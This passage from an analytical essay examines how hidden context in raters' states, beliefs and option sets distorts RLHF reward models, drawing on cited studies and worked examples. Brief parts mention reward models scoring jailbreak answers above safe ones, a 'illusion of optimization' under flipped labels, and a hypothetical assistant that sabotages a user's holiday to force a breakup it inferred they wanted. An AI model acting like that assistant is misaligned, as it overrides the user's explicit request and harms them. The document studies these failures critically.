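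Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from another person. In the first experiment, a control group played the game with no further information, while a training group was also told that its decisions would train an AI it would face in a later session. The training group rejected more of the offers of $3 or less. The reported statistics imply a d of about 0.36, a modest effect.

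Those people might have been acting out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would offer them more money next time. The second experiment therefore added a group whose AI would play only against other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the group training an AI for itself, and both rejected more than the control group, with d values of roughly 0.69 and 0.62. However, players received only 5% of the outcome of one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents.

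Another possible explanation is that people who feel watched stand up for fairness more, whether or not they care what the AI learns. On every round, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer would train an AI, while the control group saw neither. A control group with the webcam and a different message would help to separate the two explanations.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report the same shift across five experiments. They also invited people back to play and told them that their answers would not train an AI. Those who had trained one earlier continued to behave differently, and the researchers attribute this to habit.

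Nobody has shown the same thing with preference labels. Paid raters usually know they are helping to train a model, which puts them all in the training group, so the effect gives no reason to expect their answers to vary from day to day. It could, however, create a gap between their labels and the feedback companies gather from ordinary use. Someone might enjoy a flattering reply as a user but mark it down as a rater to discourage flattery. A company that pools the two kinds of data would then be mixing what people like with what they think an AI should do.

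### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly and much worse if it doesn't. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters' preferences in cases like this depend on how capable they think the AI is. Two people who care equally about speed and safety could give opposite labels because one trusts the car and the other doesn't.

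To test this, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. Both clips in a pair covered the same route, but one showed faster driving and the other showed more cautious driving. The final analysis included 46 people in each group.

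People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, which means that, ignoring ties, a random person from the crash group would give more cautious answers than a random person from the good-driver group about 66% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so the study doesn't show which of the two videos caused the difference.

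The analysis also used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. That could distort the comparison, because the video may have changed which questions people felt confident about as well as how they answered. Besides lowering someone's opinion of one car, a crash may remind them that driving is dangerous, in which case they would prefer caution from any driver. Showing a crash by a different car, clearly unrelated to the one being trained, would be a useful control.

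If beliefs do matter, a label can be wrong even though the rater's values are steady and sensible. Dandekar and colleagues illustrated this with simulated raters and an agent crossing a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares. When the agent moved perfectly and the raters knew it, the trained agent averaged a return of 7.9. When they wrongly believed that it moved at random half the time, the return fell to 3.5. When the agent really did move at random half the time, raters' mistaken belief that it moved perfectly lowered the return from −7.4 to −8.5.

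When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, simulated raters who assumed it was perfect got better results than those who knew how often it moved at random (3.1 against 1.5). So the simulation supports the general idea that raters shouldn't badly misjudge the agent, but not a strict rule that more accurate beliefs always produce better training.

It's less clear how much this applies to chatbots, since a rater comparing two finished poems doesn't need to predict what the model will do next. But a rater comparing two plans for an AI agent to reorganize a company's files has to predict what the agent will do, and might well give different labels if they had just read about an agent deleting a database.

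### Other options on offer

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a fixed score, which implies that a third response can't change how A compares with B. Research on consumer choice has found several exceptions. In the decoy effect, adding an option that is similar to A but clearly worse makes A more attractive. In the compromise effect, adding extremes on either side makes the middle option more attractive. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes both effects as bonuses that the other options present add to an option's score.

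Suppose A is a detailed answer with a score of 0, and B is a concise one with a score of 0.3. A third answer, C, is as long as A but contains obvious mistakes, and has a score of −2. The chance of choosing each answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the available answers. The last row of the table shows the chances if adding C raises A's score by 0.5.

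| Answers on offer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 43% | 57% | |
| A, B and C, with fixed scores | 40% | 54% | 5% |
| A, B and C, with a decoy effect | 53% | 43% | 4% |

With fixed scores, adding C takes a few choices from both A and B, and B stays ahead. Under the decoy effect, adding C, a bad answer, raises A's share by ten points, so A overtakes B. Fixed scores cannot produce this, because adding an option can only reduce the other options' shares. A compromise effect works the same way, except that a medium-length answer gains when a very short one and a very long one are both present.

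In *Learning Choice Functions*, Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019) call a choice context-dependent when the other available options can reverse the preference between two options. They tested models that allow for these reversals on problems such as search results and hotel bookings, not on chatbot responses. No one seems to have firmly demonstrated such a reversal in preference labels for language models.

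Raters who see only two responses at a time have no decoy on the screen, though a bad response in the previous pair might influence them in a similar way. The risk is greater when they rank many responses together, as Ouyang and colleagues' raters did with up to nine. Splitting such a ranking into pairs removes the record of what else was on the list. In the example, A would beat B 55% of the time, and a reward model trained on those pairs would score A above B because of C.

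### Which influences are largest?

Four of the effects can be roughly compared in standard deviations. The figure for beliefs is converted from Cliff's delta, assuming that answers follow a bell curve. The figure for order is a rough conversion from points on the slider.

| Influence | Approximate size | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the answers train an AI | 0.4–0.7 | Offers of money |
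| Seeing the AI drive badly instead of well | 0.6 | Driving videos |
| Hearing responses instead of reading them | Nearly 0.5, in a direction that depends on the prompt | Chatbot responses |
| Coming second instead of first | 0.1 | Chatbot responses |

The three largest effects are too close and too uncertain to rank firmly, but all three are probably larger than the effect of order, at least in the settings where researchers measured them. Rewording a question can also matter more than order. The second version of the PluriHarms reactor request had an average score 15 points lower than the first.

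The effect of scoring versus choosing doesn't fit on this scale. If format changes never cancelled out ordinary inconsistency, the 12% of opposite answers would be an upper limit on the reversals caused by the format in that study, but the true effect could be close to zero. Wu's 91% doesn't belong in the ranking because it measures how often people missed a swap, not how much their preferences changed.

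## What does a reward model learn when context is left out?

A reward model trained without context learns a single ranking that averages over the conditions its raters were in. The average depends on how often each response beats the others, not on how much better it is, which can produce odd rankings. Random mistakes by raters do little damage to the ranking, but an error that raters share can reverse it.

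### A utility that depends on something unseen

This section takes its mathematical treatment of hidden context from *Distributional Preference Learning* by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023). They write the utility of a response, meaning how good the rater thinks it is, as u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context, such as who the rater is, which instructions they followed or how tired they were. The paper's own examples include the day of the week, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) includes "situational factors" in its description of their model.

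For a given z, the rater picks the response with the higher utility, or chooses at random if the two are equal. The labels reveal only the average over all values of z:

p(a, b) = P[u(a, z) > u(b, z)] + ½ P[u(a, z) = u(b, z)]

Suppose raters are rested 60% of the time and tired 40% of the time. They compare a detailed answer, D, with a brief one, B. The utilities are invented.

| | Rested (60%) | Tired (40%) | Mean |
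|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer, D | 6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Brief answer, B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

D wins 60% of comparisons, although B has the higher mean. A Bradley–Terry model trained on these labels scores D higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41. It would learn the same gap if raters had a mild, steady preference for D and sometimes made mistakes.

No training method can recover the mean from such labels, even with unlimited data. If D were worth 4.9 to a tired rater instead of 0, every choice between D and B would stay the same, but D's mean would rise to 5.56 and overtake B's. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that every method that learns only from comparisons like these gets the mean order wrong for some set of utilities.

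### Why training ranks responses by Borda count

With only two responses, the reward model gives the higher score to the one that wins more often. With three or more, it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the responses in the set, counting a comparison with itself as a half.

Now add a third answer, C, which is worth 4 whether the rater is rested or tired. It is always worse than B.

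| | Against D | Against B | Against C | Borda count | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 3.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 4 |

B now ranks above D, even though raters still pick D over B 60% of the time. B ranks higher because it beats C every time, whereas D loses to C whenever the rater is tired. The decoy effect can also reverse an order when a poor option appears, but it does so by changing what people choose, and here raters' choices between B and D stay the same.

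Raising a response's score raises its predicted chance of beating each rival, so training adjusts the score until the response's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. The proof relies on this equality. For these three answers, the fitted scores are about 0 for D, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

| Comparison | Rate in the labels | Rate the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| D beats B | 60% | 42% |
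| D beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but the totals match. D's two rates add to 120% in both columns, and B's add to 140% (40 + 100 in the labels, 58 + 82 in the predictions). Since a higher score always means more predicted wins against the same set of responses, the response with more actual wins must get the higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short version of this theorem's proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace its central equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry.

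In this example, adding C happens to put D and B in the order of their means, but the model ranks D above C even though C has the higher mean. And if only the rested judgement should count, D was the right winner and adding C made the ranking wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which adding a third response moves the ranking away from the order of the means. One response is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest, another is worth 3 in 90% and 1 in the rest, and a third is always worth 2. The first has the highest mean (6, against 2.8 and 2) and beats each of the others 60% of the time. The second still gets the highest Borda count, because it beats the third 90% of the time.

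### What the ranking leaves out

A response's Borda count can also be read as its average rank across contexts, with the responses ranked from best to worst in each one. A tired rater's strong dislike of D therefore only puts D in last place, the same rank it would get if that rater valued it at 3.9.

Leaving out context discards strong feelings held by a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Poorer students lose much more from this than the majority gains. But the researchers also point out that giving full weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

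The ranking also depends on which responses the raters saw. The table assumed that D, B and C came up equally often. B ranks above D only when C makes up more than 20% of the responses drawn for comparison. A language model often produces many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can change the learned scores. So a reward model's preference between detailed and brief answers could depend on how many mediocre answers like C are in the batch.

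Later training can turn a small gap in score into a large change in behaviour. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of each response by exp(β × score), where a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write D or B, and β is 10. If the reward model learned from comparisons of D and B alone, the finished model would write D about 58 times as often as B. If the comparisons also included C, it would write B about 21 times as often as D.

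The theorem assumes unlimited labels and lets each response take any score, whereas a real reward model is one network that must score every response. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some restricted models can rank a response below one that every rater likes less. So we shouldn't expect a real reward model to follow Borda count exactly. But in a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, where hidden context affected only the top fifth of the options, the learned scores followed Borda count closely and departed from the mean.

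They also tested hidden context in a language model, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Raters had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each kind of label separately and on a mixture that didn't record which criterion the rater had used. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

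| Labels used for training | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Matched raters' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness | 4% | 50% |
| Both, mixed | 25% | 68% |

The mixed model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness but preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreaks. This is good evidence that leaving out context can matter for safety, although it doesn't test the Borda formula itself. The team also had to make the context harder to guess. In the original data, models could tell from the prompt which kind of label applied, because most of the prompts for harmlessness were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. Context does less harm when the prompt gives it away, but a prompt will rarely reveal whether the rater was tired. (The paper's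 proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one.)

### When averaging helps

Some hidden context is harmless. If tiredness lowered the utility of every response by two points, no choice would change. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the trained model ranks responses correctly by mean utility when hidden context adds random variation that is independent for each response and has the same distribution for all of them. A tired rater who misjudges every response a little, in no particular direction, roughly fits this case. The problem in the example arises because tiredness affects detailed answers but not brief ones.

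Developers sometimes collect several labels for each pair and take a majority vote. Suppose the rested choice is the right one, so each rater is right 60% of the time. If five raters are rested or tired independently of one another, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

If all five annotators work the same late shift and are always in the same state, their five votes give no more information than one, and the figure stays at 60%.

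| Raters | Majority right, independent states | Majority right, one shared state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 60% |
| 25 | 85% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% |

The middle column follows the Condorcet jury theorem, an old result about voting that holds when voters are better than chance and vote independently. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) emphasizes the independence condition.

Raters will usually fall somewhere between the two columns. If γ is the correlation between any two raters' errors, *Odds Law* (2026) gives the number of independent raters that n correlated ones are worth, in terms of how much their vote share varies:

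effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)γ]

With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters provide about as much information as ten independent ones. The same correction for correlation raised the number of raters needed for the hunger experiment.

*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that groups with the same correlation between pairs of voters can still differ greatly in how often the majority is right. For a large group, the most important factor is whether the shared influence pushes people's accuracy below 50%. If a bad day lowers everyone's accuracy from 80% to 60%, a large enough group will still almost always reach the right verdict, but if it lowers accuracy to 40%, the group will almost always be wrong on bad days, and adding raters makes an error more likely.

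Most reward models learn from individual labels rather than majority votes, so they also pick up changes in raters' preferences that are too small to change the majority's choice. Spreading the labelling across different work shifts doesn't remove the problem either. If tired raters tend to favour brief answers and 40% of labels come from tired raters, those labels will make up 40% of the average however many people the company hires.

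Raters can share an error even when none of them is in an unusual state. *RLHS* (2025) describes people who rate an assistant's advice before they know how it turned out. They may give a high score to a false answer that sounds promising, and other raters who see that answer at the same stage can make the same mistake.

### What happens when someone flips the labels

Wu's study also measured how much damage wrong labels do, in addition to running the experiment on swapped choices. Wu flipped a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, so that the rejected response became the preferred one. He then trained two reward models on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and Gemma, with 2 billion.

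Wu tracked the reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred response's score exceeds the rejected one's. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and flipping 33% halved it for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response scored higher, hardly changed at first. For DeBERTa, it started at roughly 67%.

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
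|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

Arithmetic explains most of this. If raters prefer a response with probability p and someone flips a random share s of the labels, the new rate is

p′ = 0.5 + (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5)

Random flips pull every preference towards 50%, but they can't push it past 50% unless more than half the labels are flipped. Raters preferred the goldfish poem 80% of the time. Flipping 22% of the labels lowers that rate to 67% and halves the gap in score. The poem still scores higher, so an accuracy test would show no change.

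By the same formula, the gap should halve when 25% of labels are flipped, so Gemma held up better than expected. That could be a quirk of how large networks learn, or it could come from the curve Wu fitted, since he tested no flip rates between 30% and 50%.

Halving every score halves the margins but leaves the ranking unchanged, and a developer can compensate by weakening the penalty in the next stage of training. The more serious problem is that the remaining signal is harder to separate from chance patterns in the data. With only 10% of labels flipped, the DeBERTa model's ranking changed on 11% of the test pairs, although some of those changes were corrections and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

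Wu then flipped 30% of the labels, selecting pairs by the size of their margins. Most of the signal survived when he flipped the pairs with the largest margins, but both models lost nearly all of it when he flipped those with the smallest. Flipping the smallest-margin pairs changed DeBERTa's predictions on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the largest-margin pairs.

Wu attributes the finding to reward models learning disproportionately from close calls. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a wrong label given with confidence on a clear case should also cause a large update to the model. If the finding holds for other datasets, it is worrying, since the kidney studies found that people change their answers most on close decisions.

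Finally, Wu tested whether damaged reward models choose worse responses. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model choose among them, and scored the choices with a model trained on the unaltered labels. The undamaged model's choices scored 0.335 points higher than random picks. This gain shrank as he flipped more labels, and was practically zero when 50% were flipped.

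Meanwhile, every damaged model gave its own choices higher scores as N rose, which Wu describes as an illusion of optimization. Both results were inevitable, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, and the highest of 64 scores is almost always higher than the highest of four, whatever the scores mean. Still, a developer who watched only the reward model's own scores would see steady improvement. The loss at lower rates of flipping is more informative, although the judge was another reward model trained on the same dataset, not a person.

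All of these flips were artificial. The random ones were unrelated to the content of the responses, which makes them about the least harmful kind of error a dataset can contain. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes that real flips depend on the content of the pair, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) similarly argues that they cluster on ambiguous prompts.

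The targeted flips are closer to this but too extreme, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while a rater torn between two responses would pick each about half the time. Wu also didn't test flips that all go in one direction, such as towards the shorter response, which would best imitate a shared rater state.

### If labels are this unreliable, why do chatbots work?

Companies have trained very useful chatbots on labels with all of these faults, so if hidden context badly distorted reward models, we might expect to have noticed.

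*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) provides a strong argument against worrying about random error in labels. It replaced some of the labels used to train a reward model with random ones and tested the results on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with agreed answers. The average score was 0.80 with 25% random labels, 0.76 with 50% and 0.72 with 75%. It dropped to 0.53, close to guessing, only when every label was random. About half of random labels are right by chance, so when 75% are random, roughly 38% are wrong. As the random share rose from 25% to 75%, the score on difficult chat questions fell from 0.68 to 0.55, while the score on ordinary chat fell only from 0.93 to 0.87.

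There are also theoretical reasons to expect RLHF to cope with conflicting preferences. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why it performs so well when it can fail to choose a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. In the example with three answers, D is such a response, and Borda count ranks it second. They attribute this performance to most datasets having only one label for each pair. With one label, a pair's recorded preference is always unanimous, and if one response beats all the others in the data, training gives it the highest score.

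This is weak because the "majority" is a single rater, who may have been tired. Suppose a different rater labels each of the three pairs in the example, and each rater has a 40% chance of being tired. D would win both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and B would win both of its comparisons 40% of the time. The other 24% of the time, the labels would form a cycle, with D beating B, B beating C and C beating D. Collecting one label per pair doesn't remove hidden context from the data, and a reward model that generalizes across thousands of similar prompts will still average over it.

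*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) offers a better defence of RLHF. It compares the average usefulness of a model trained with RLHF with the best that any model could achieve for users who want different things. Earlier work had found that the gap could be enormous in the worst case. The paper shows that RLHF comes close to the best possible average when the responses that raters compare resemble those the model would have written before RLHF. When the two differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless they differ greatly. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the two papers make different assumptions. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that a rater in a given state always picks the better response, so the labels don't show how much better it is. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues use a Bradley–Terry model of each user, in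 which people choose less consistently when two responses are close in value to them, so the labels give some indication of how strong a preference is.

The result makes it less likely that ordinary differences between people ruin RLHF, but it is less reassuring about rater state. A model can be close to the best possible average for its raters, in the states they were in when they labelled the data, and still be wrong for its users. For example, a tired rater's dislike of detail would count fully toward that average, even if most users were fresh when they read the answers.

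Good performance is also weak evidence that the labels were sound. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, had affected the choice of preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Developers used the dataset for months before someone found the bug by inspecting the data by hand. A sceptic could reasonably reply that this shows how little the labels matter, but it also shows that developers can miss serious flaws in a dataset, and a modest tilt towards brief or soothing answers would be much harder to spot.

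The objection refutes the claim that unstable labels make RLHF unworkable. It is much weaker against the concern that raters' labels shift in the same direction on a particular kind of question, such as how much comfort to offer someone in distress. A chatbot could be slightly wrong on all such questions and still be excellent at everything else. If rater state does cause such a shift, the model would learn it in training.

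## Which of a person's differing answers should count?

When a person's answers change with their state, developers have to decide whether to learn from the change or ignore it. A hungry person has good reason to want lunch, for example, but hunger shouldn't lead them to refuse someone parole. Keswani and colleagues want AI to follow "legitimate" changes in people's moral views and to ignore those caused by inattention, bias or other arbitrary influences. Developers can't tell from the answers alone which kind of change has happened, and every general rule for deciding which answers should count fails in some cases.

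In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) suggest asking whether an influence would still matter if someone else made the decision. If a colleague orders your lunch, you will still be hungry when you eat it, so your hunger is part of the experience. If another judge takes over a parole hearing, the first judge's hunger no longer matters and the prisoner's case is unchanged, so that hunger was only a condition of the choice.

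This test suits preference labels because raters usually judge on behalf of someone else. The effect of one rater's missed lunch disappears when another rater takes over, but the difference between hearing a response and reading it remains, because the user of a voice assistant will also hear the response. In the Amsterdam snack study, hunger at delivery was part of the experience of eating the snack, while hunger a week earlier affected only the choice.

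Knowing that an influence on someone's answers is arbitrary doesn't show which answer is right. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug at about $3 when choosing between it and money. Students who had already received the mug wanted about $7 to give it up. Owning the mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but $3 could be too low or $7 too high.

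### Five candidate answers

Suppose a rater compares the same two answers, one detailed and one brief, on five days. She is tired from Monday to Wednesday and picks the brief one each time. On Thursday and Friday she is rested and picks the detailed one.

| Which answer counts | Result |
|---|---|
| The latest | Detailed |
| The average | Brief, by three to two |
| The calm or informed one | Detailed |
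| The one she endorses on reflection | Whichever she stands by after seeing all five labels |
| The one that suits the situation of use | Perhaps brief for commuters and detailed for people at a desk |

The case for using the latest answer is strongest when the person has learned something. In two of the four groups in the kidney study, people's decision rules became simpler over the sessions, perhaps because they were working out what mattered to them. But a later answer may also differ because the rater was tired by then. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that always follows the latest instruction would defeat the purpose of the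 first one.

Averaging a person's answers, which ordinary reward models roughly do already, works when the answers differ randomly but not when they differ systematically. If the rater has really changed her mind, averaging also gives weight to a view she no longer holds.

A calm answer seems right for choosing next week's snack, since today's hunger will have passed. But the hot-cold empathy gap also leads calm people to underestimate the effect of strong feelings. A calm rater comparing replies to a bereaved person may undervalue comfort because she isn't grieving herself. Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar dispute about self-control. Some people trust choices made in advance, when temptation is weaker, while others think people fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. Favoring informed answers is easier to defend than favoring calm ones, because a rater who learns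 that a response contains a false claim has a good reason to mark it down.

Reflection lets people apply their own standards instead of the developer's, but the result may depend on which arguments they hear. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite a 1974 experiment on a puzzle about gambles. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one side. The essay *The self-unalignment problem* adds that consulting people's preferences about their own preferences may only move the conflict to that higher level, because several combinations of preferences at the two levels could each be stable.

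The risk is greater still when an AI does the reflecting. In an example from the essay, a user asks an assistant to choose a nice holiday for them and their partner. The assistant simulates years of the user's inner dialogue, concludes that the user really wants to break up, and books a horrible holiday to cause the breakup.

The best default is probably to count the answer a person would give in the situation where the response will be used. This gives developers a reason to disregard a rater's tiredness without deciding which of her answers expresses her true self. However, they need to know how people will use the response, and the user's own preferences may also conflict. Someone who is furious with a colleague might welcome help with an abusive email tonight and regret it tomorrow.

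### Ranking only what people never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel's own method avoids choosing between the answers. They use the term *ancillary condition* for a feature of the choice that may affect behaviour but that an adviser treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Examples include the order of the options, the time of the choice and which option is the default. Their rule ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when both are available, under any ancillary condition:

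x P* y if, for every set of options X containing both x and y, and every condition d, the person does not choose y from (X, d)

In the earlier example, raters ranked a detailed answer D, a brief answer B and a mediocre answer C differently when rested and when tired. If we treat tiredness as an ancillary condition, the rule ranks only one of the three pairs.

| Pair | Choice when rested | Choice when tired | Ranking |
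|---|---|---|---|
| D and B | D | B | None |
| D and C | D | C | None |
| B and C | B | B | B above C |

A developer following this ranking would train the model to avoid C when B is possible, but would have no instruction about D. An ordinary reward model would rank B, C and D.

The rule can't produce a cycle in which A ranks above B, B above C and C above A. Such a cycle would rule out every option when all three were offered, leaving the person nothing to choose. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice the person made. When each state has its own consistent ranking, their rule places one option above another exactly when every state's ranking does.

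The strict rule leaves many pairs unranked. If every session in Boerstler and colleagues' second kidney experiment counts as a separate condition, the rule would leave at least one of the six repeated pairs unranked for 47 of the 52 people. Occasional slips make this worse, since someone who prefers A but picks B by mistake 5% of the time has only a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of choosing A ten times in a row. Developers would need to allow for some errors and decide which answers count as errors.

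People are usually consistent when one option is plainly better, so the rule keeps the easy comparisons and drops many of the hard ones. That is a loss for training, since developers probably don't need much help from raters to identify plainly bad responses. The rule also requires repeated questions under known conditions, which preference datasets rarely include.

Bernheim and Rangel allow developers to recover some rankings by excluding choices that are poor guides, such as those people made while confused or manipulated. Excluding the tired choices here would give D above B above C. Excluding the rested ones would give B above C above D. The exclusion therefore decides whether D ranks first or last, and Bernheim and Rangel want anyone who excludes choices to say so openly and justify it. For tiredness, a developer could test whether tired raters miss more factual errors. If they do, the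 developer has a reason to exclude their labels without assuming that detailed answers are better.

Whether hunger counts as an ancillary condition can depend on what a person is judging. Bernheim and Rangel don't treat it as one in their own examples, because it affects how much a person benefits from food. They would describe a meal by what the person eats in each state of hunger. But when someone rates a chatbot's advice to another person, Bernheim and Rangel's delegation test suggests that hunger is an ancillary condition.

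### Is there a rational self underneath?

Infante and colleagues object to a more ambitious approach, which they call *preference purification*. An economist or developer who uses it treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. They argue that this assumes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives little reason to believe such an agent exists.

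Their best argument is a thought experiment about Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently on a cafeteria counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Logic doesn't determine how he should weigh health against pleasure, so he may find that neither option is better overall. If he then takes the cake because it is at the front, he has made no error of reasoning. Correcting all of Joe's mistakes therefore wouldn't necessarily stop the display from affecting his choice.

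Even a rested, attentive expert comparing two good poems might pick the first because she read it first, and she may have no deeper preference that the order has hidden. Collecting labels under ideal conditions would reduce inattention but wouldn't guarantee a stable answer.

The objection has limits, which Infante and colleagues partly accept. When several companies sell exactly the same energy at different prices, paying more can reasonably be called a mistake. The closest equivalent for raters is preferring a response because they missed a false statement in it. The objection is also weaker against Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, which leaves conflicting choices unranked, than against the later step of excluding some of them.

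A reply called *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. On the structural account, a purified preference needn't come from a hidden agent. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't obviously solve SuperReasoner's problem, because more than one set of preferences can be coherent. For example, someone who always takes the cake is as consistent as someone who always takes the fruit.

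Developers can justify discarding labels from exhausted raters by arguing that exhaustion makes a label worse evidence of whether the response will serve the user. This claim is more modest than positing an inner rational agent, and developers can test it wherever they have an independent check on the response.

### Why behaviour can't separate wants from mistakes

It might seem that enough data would reveal which choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it can't, even if an AI can perfectly predict what a person will do in every situation. They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes every bias and weakness. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and has to work out both parts of

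p(R) = π

For any reward function R, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. The table shows this for a rater who always picks the detailed answer when rested and the brief one when tired.

| What the rater wants | How well she chooses | What a developer should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed answers | Badly when tired | Write detailed answers |
| Brief answers | Badly when rested | Write brief answers |
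| Detailed when rested, brief when tired | Always well | Adapt to the user's state |
| Brief when rested, detailed when tired | Always badly | Do the opposite of what she picks |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit | Nothing |

All five explanations fit her choices perfectly, and collecting more of the same choices will never rule any of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably exclude the absurd ones either. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that generates the behaviour must contain roughly enough information to describe it. A fixed habit needs hardly anything more, so it is among the simplest explanations. The explanation that the rater wants the reverse of everything and always chooses badly is about as simple as the sensible one,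 because it only adds two minus signs.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. This is a conjecture, and all the results about simplicity depend on using a reasonable programming language. The basic result, that behaviour fits any set of wants, doesn't depend on the conjecture or the choice of language.

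To make progress, an AI needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. People constantly rely on these when they judge one another, and often agree. If the AI assumes that tiredness makes judgement worse and never better, it can rule out the second row of the table, but not the third. If it also assumes that the rater wants the same thing in both states, that she has preferences, and that she doesn't always choose badly, only the first row remains.

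Asking the rater to explain her answers is useful but doesn't avoid the problem. If she says she was tired and wants to withdraw Monday's label, we still have to assume that her later statement is more reliable than her earlier choice. That assumption is often sensible, but we can't prove it from her behaviour.

We could also look at how someone reaches a decision. In an example from an appendix to the paper, Alice has a very strong poker hand but Bob is betting confidently. She might call his bet because she wants to win money and judges from the cards that she probably will. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence convinces her that he has the better hand. Her call alone doesn't show which of these opposite goals she has. A programmer who could read Alice's decision procedure as code might see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner,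 provided the labels in the code meant what they seemed to. Nobody can read a rater's procedure so directly, but her stated reasons and the time she takes provide clues.

The Bradley–Terry model already makes a normative assumption, because it treats the response people choose more often as the better one. This is usually a sensible guess. The theorem shows that developers who drop this assumption have to replace it with another, and that they can't settle which one by collecting more data. It doesn't show that they should give up on preference labels.

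### Norms and reasons in place of preferences

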